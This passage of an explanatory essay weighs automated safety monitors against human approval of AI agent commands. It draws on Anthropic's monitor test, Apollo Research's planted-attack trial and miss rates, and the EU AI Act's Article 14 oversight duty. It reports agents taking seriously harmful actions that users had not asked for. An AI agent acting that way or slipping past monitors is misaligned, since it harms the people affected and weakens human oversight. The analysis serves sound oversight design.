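The argument for leaving the job to monitors is strong. In Anthropic's test, the monitor caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. A person added to the monitor would have caught another six in 1,053. False blocks usually lead to a retry instead of taking up a reviewer's time, so the cry-wolf effect is unlikely to develop.

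Monitors can also improve quickly. Trębacz and colleagues find that more powerful models are better both at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted, which should raise the hit rate and cut false flags. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research planted attacks for Anthropic's monitor to find. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If a future monitor cut the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000, the million actions would produce about 20 flags a day, half of them true, and one person could review them all in under two hours.

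Data from real use show the same pattern. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged as suspicious. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap appeared at every level of severity.

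For routine work, this argument is right. Asking people to approve hundreds of mostly harmless commands was a bad alarm system, and more training would not have fixed it. But the test compared the monitor with tired people reading prompts that were nearly always harmless, not with a careful expert who had time to study three cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and changes to a power station's controls surely count.

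Better monitors will still miss some harmful actions. At the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's test, about one of the ten harmful actions a day would get through, and at the 83% it measured on real cases, nearly two would. These rates will improve, but someone has to demonstrate the improvement. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, a company would need to plant about 3,000 cases and have the monitor catch every one. That many tests is practical for software, but the result holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones.

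When agents become safer but the monitor stays the same, a smaller share of its flags are true. If harmful actions fell from ten a day to one, the share of true flags in the original example would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The false-positive rate has to fall as fast as the rate of harmful actions to keep the flags as credible as before. With better monitors, people will probably spend much less time answering flags and more time testing the monitor, which plants tend to neglect.

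### The human oversight duty in Article 14

In the European Union, some operators will not be free to leave the job to a monitor. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply the system in such a way that the people in charge of it can, as far as is appropriate:

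- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it safely.

The duty applies to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. An amending regulation postponed it, and the law firm Cooley gives 27 July 2026 as the date that regulation enters into force. The Commission describes the high-risk systems here as safety components whose failure could endanger people's life and health. A detector that helps prevent an explosion might well qualify, but one that only helps schedule bearing inspections probably wouldn't.

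Plant experience suggests that awareness of automation bias won't help much by itself. The students who relied most on a silent alarm often did so because they were busy, and a reminder wouldn't have given them more time. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Article also mentions only the danger of relying too much on a system, not the danger that people will stop believing its warnings. It sets no measure of whether oversight works, such as the share of planted faults that overseers catch. It requires an independent check only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
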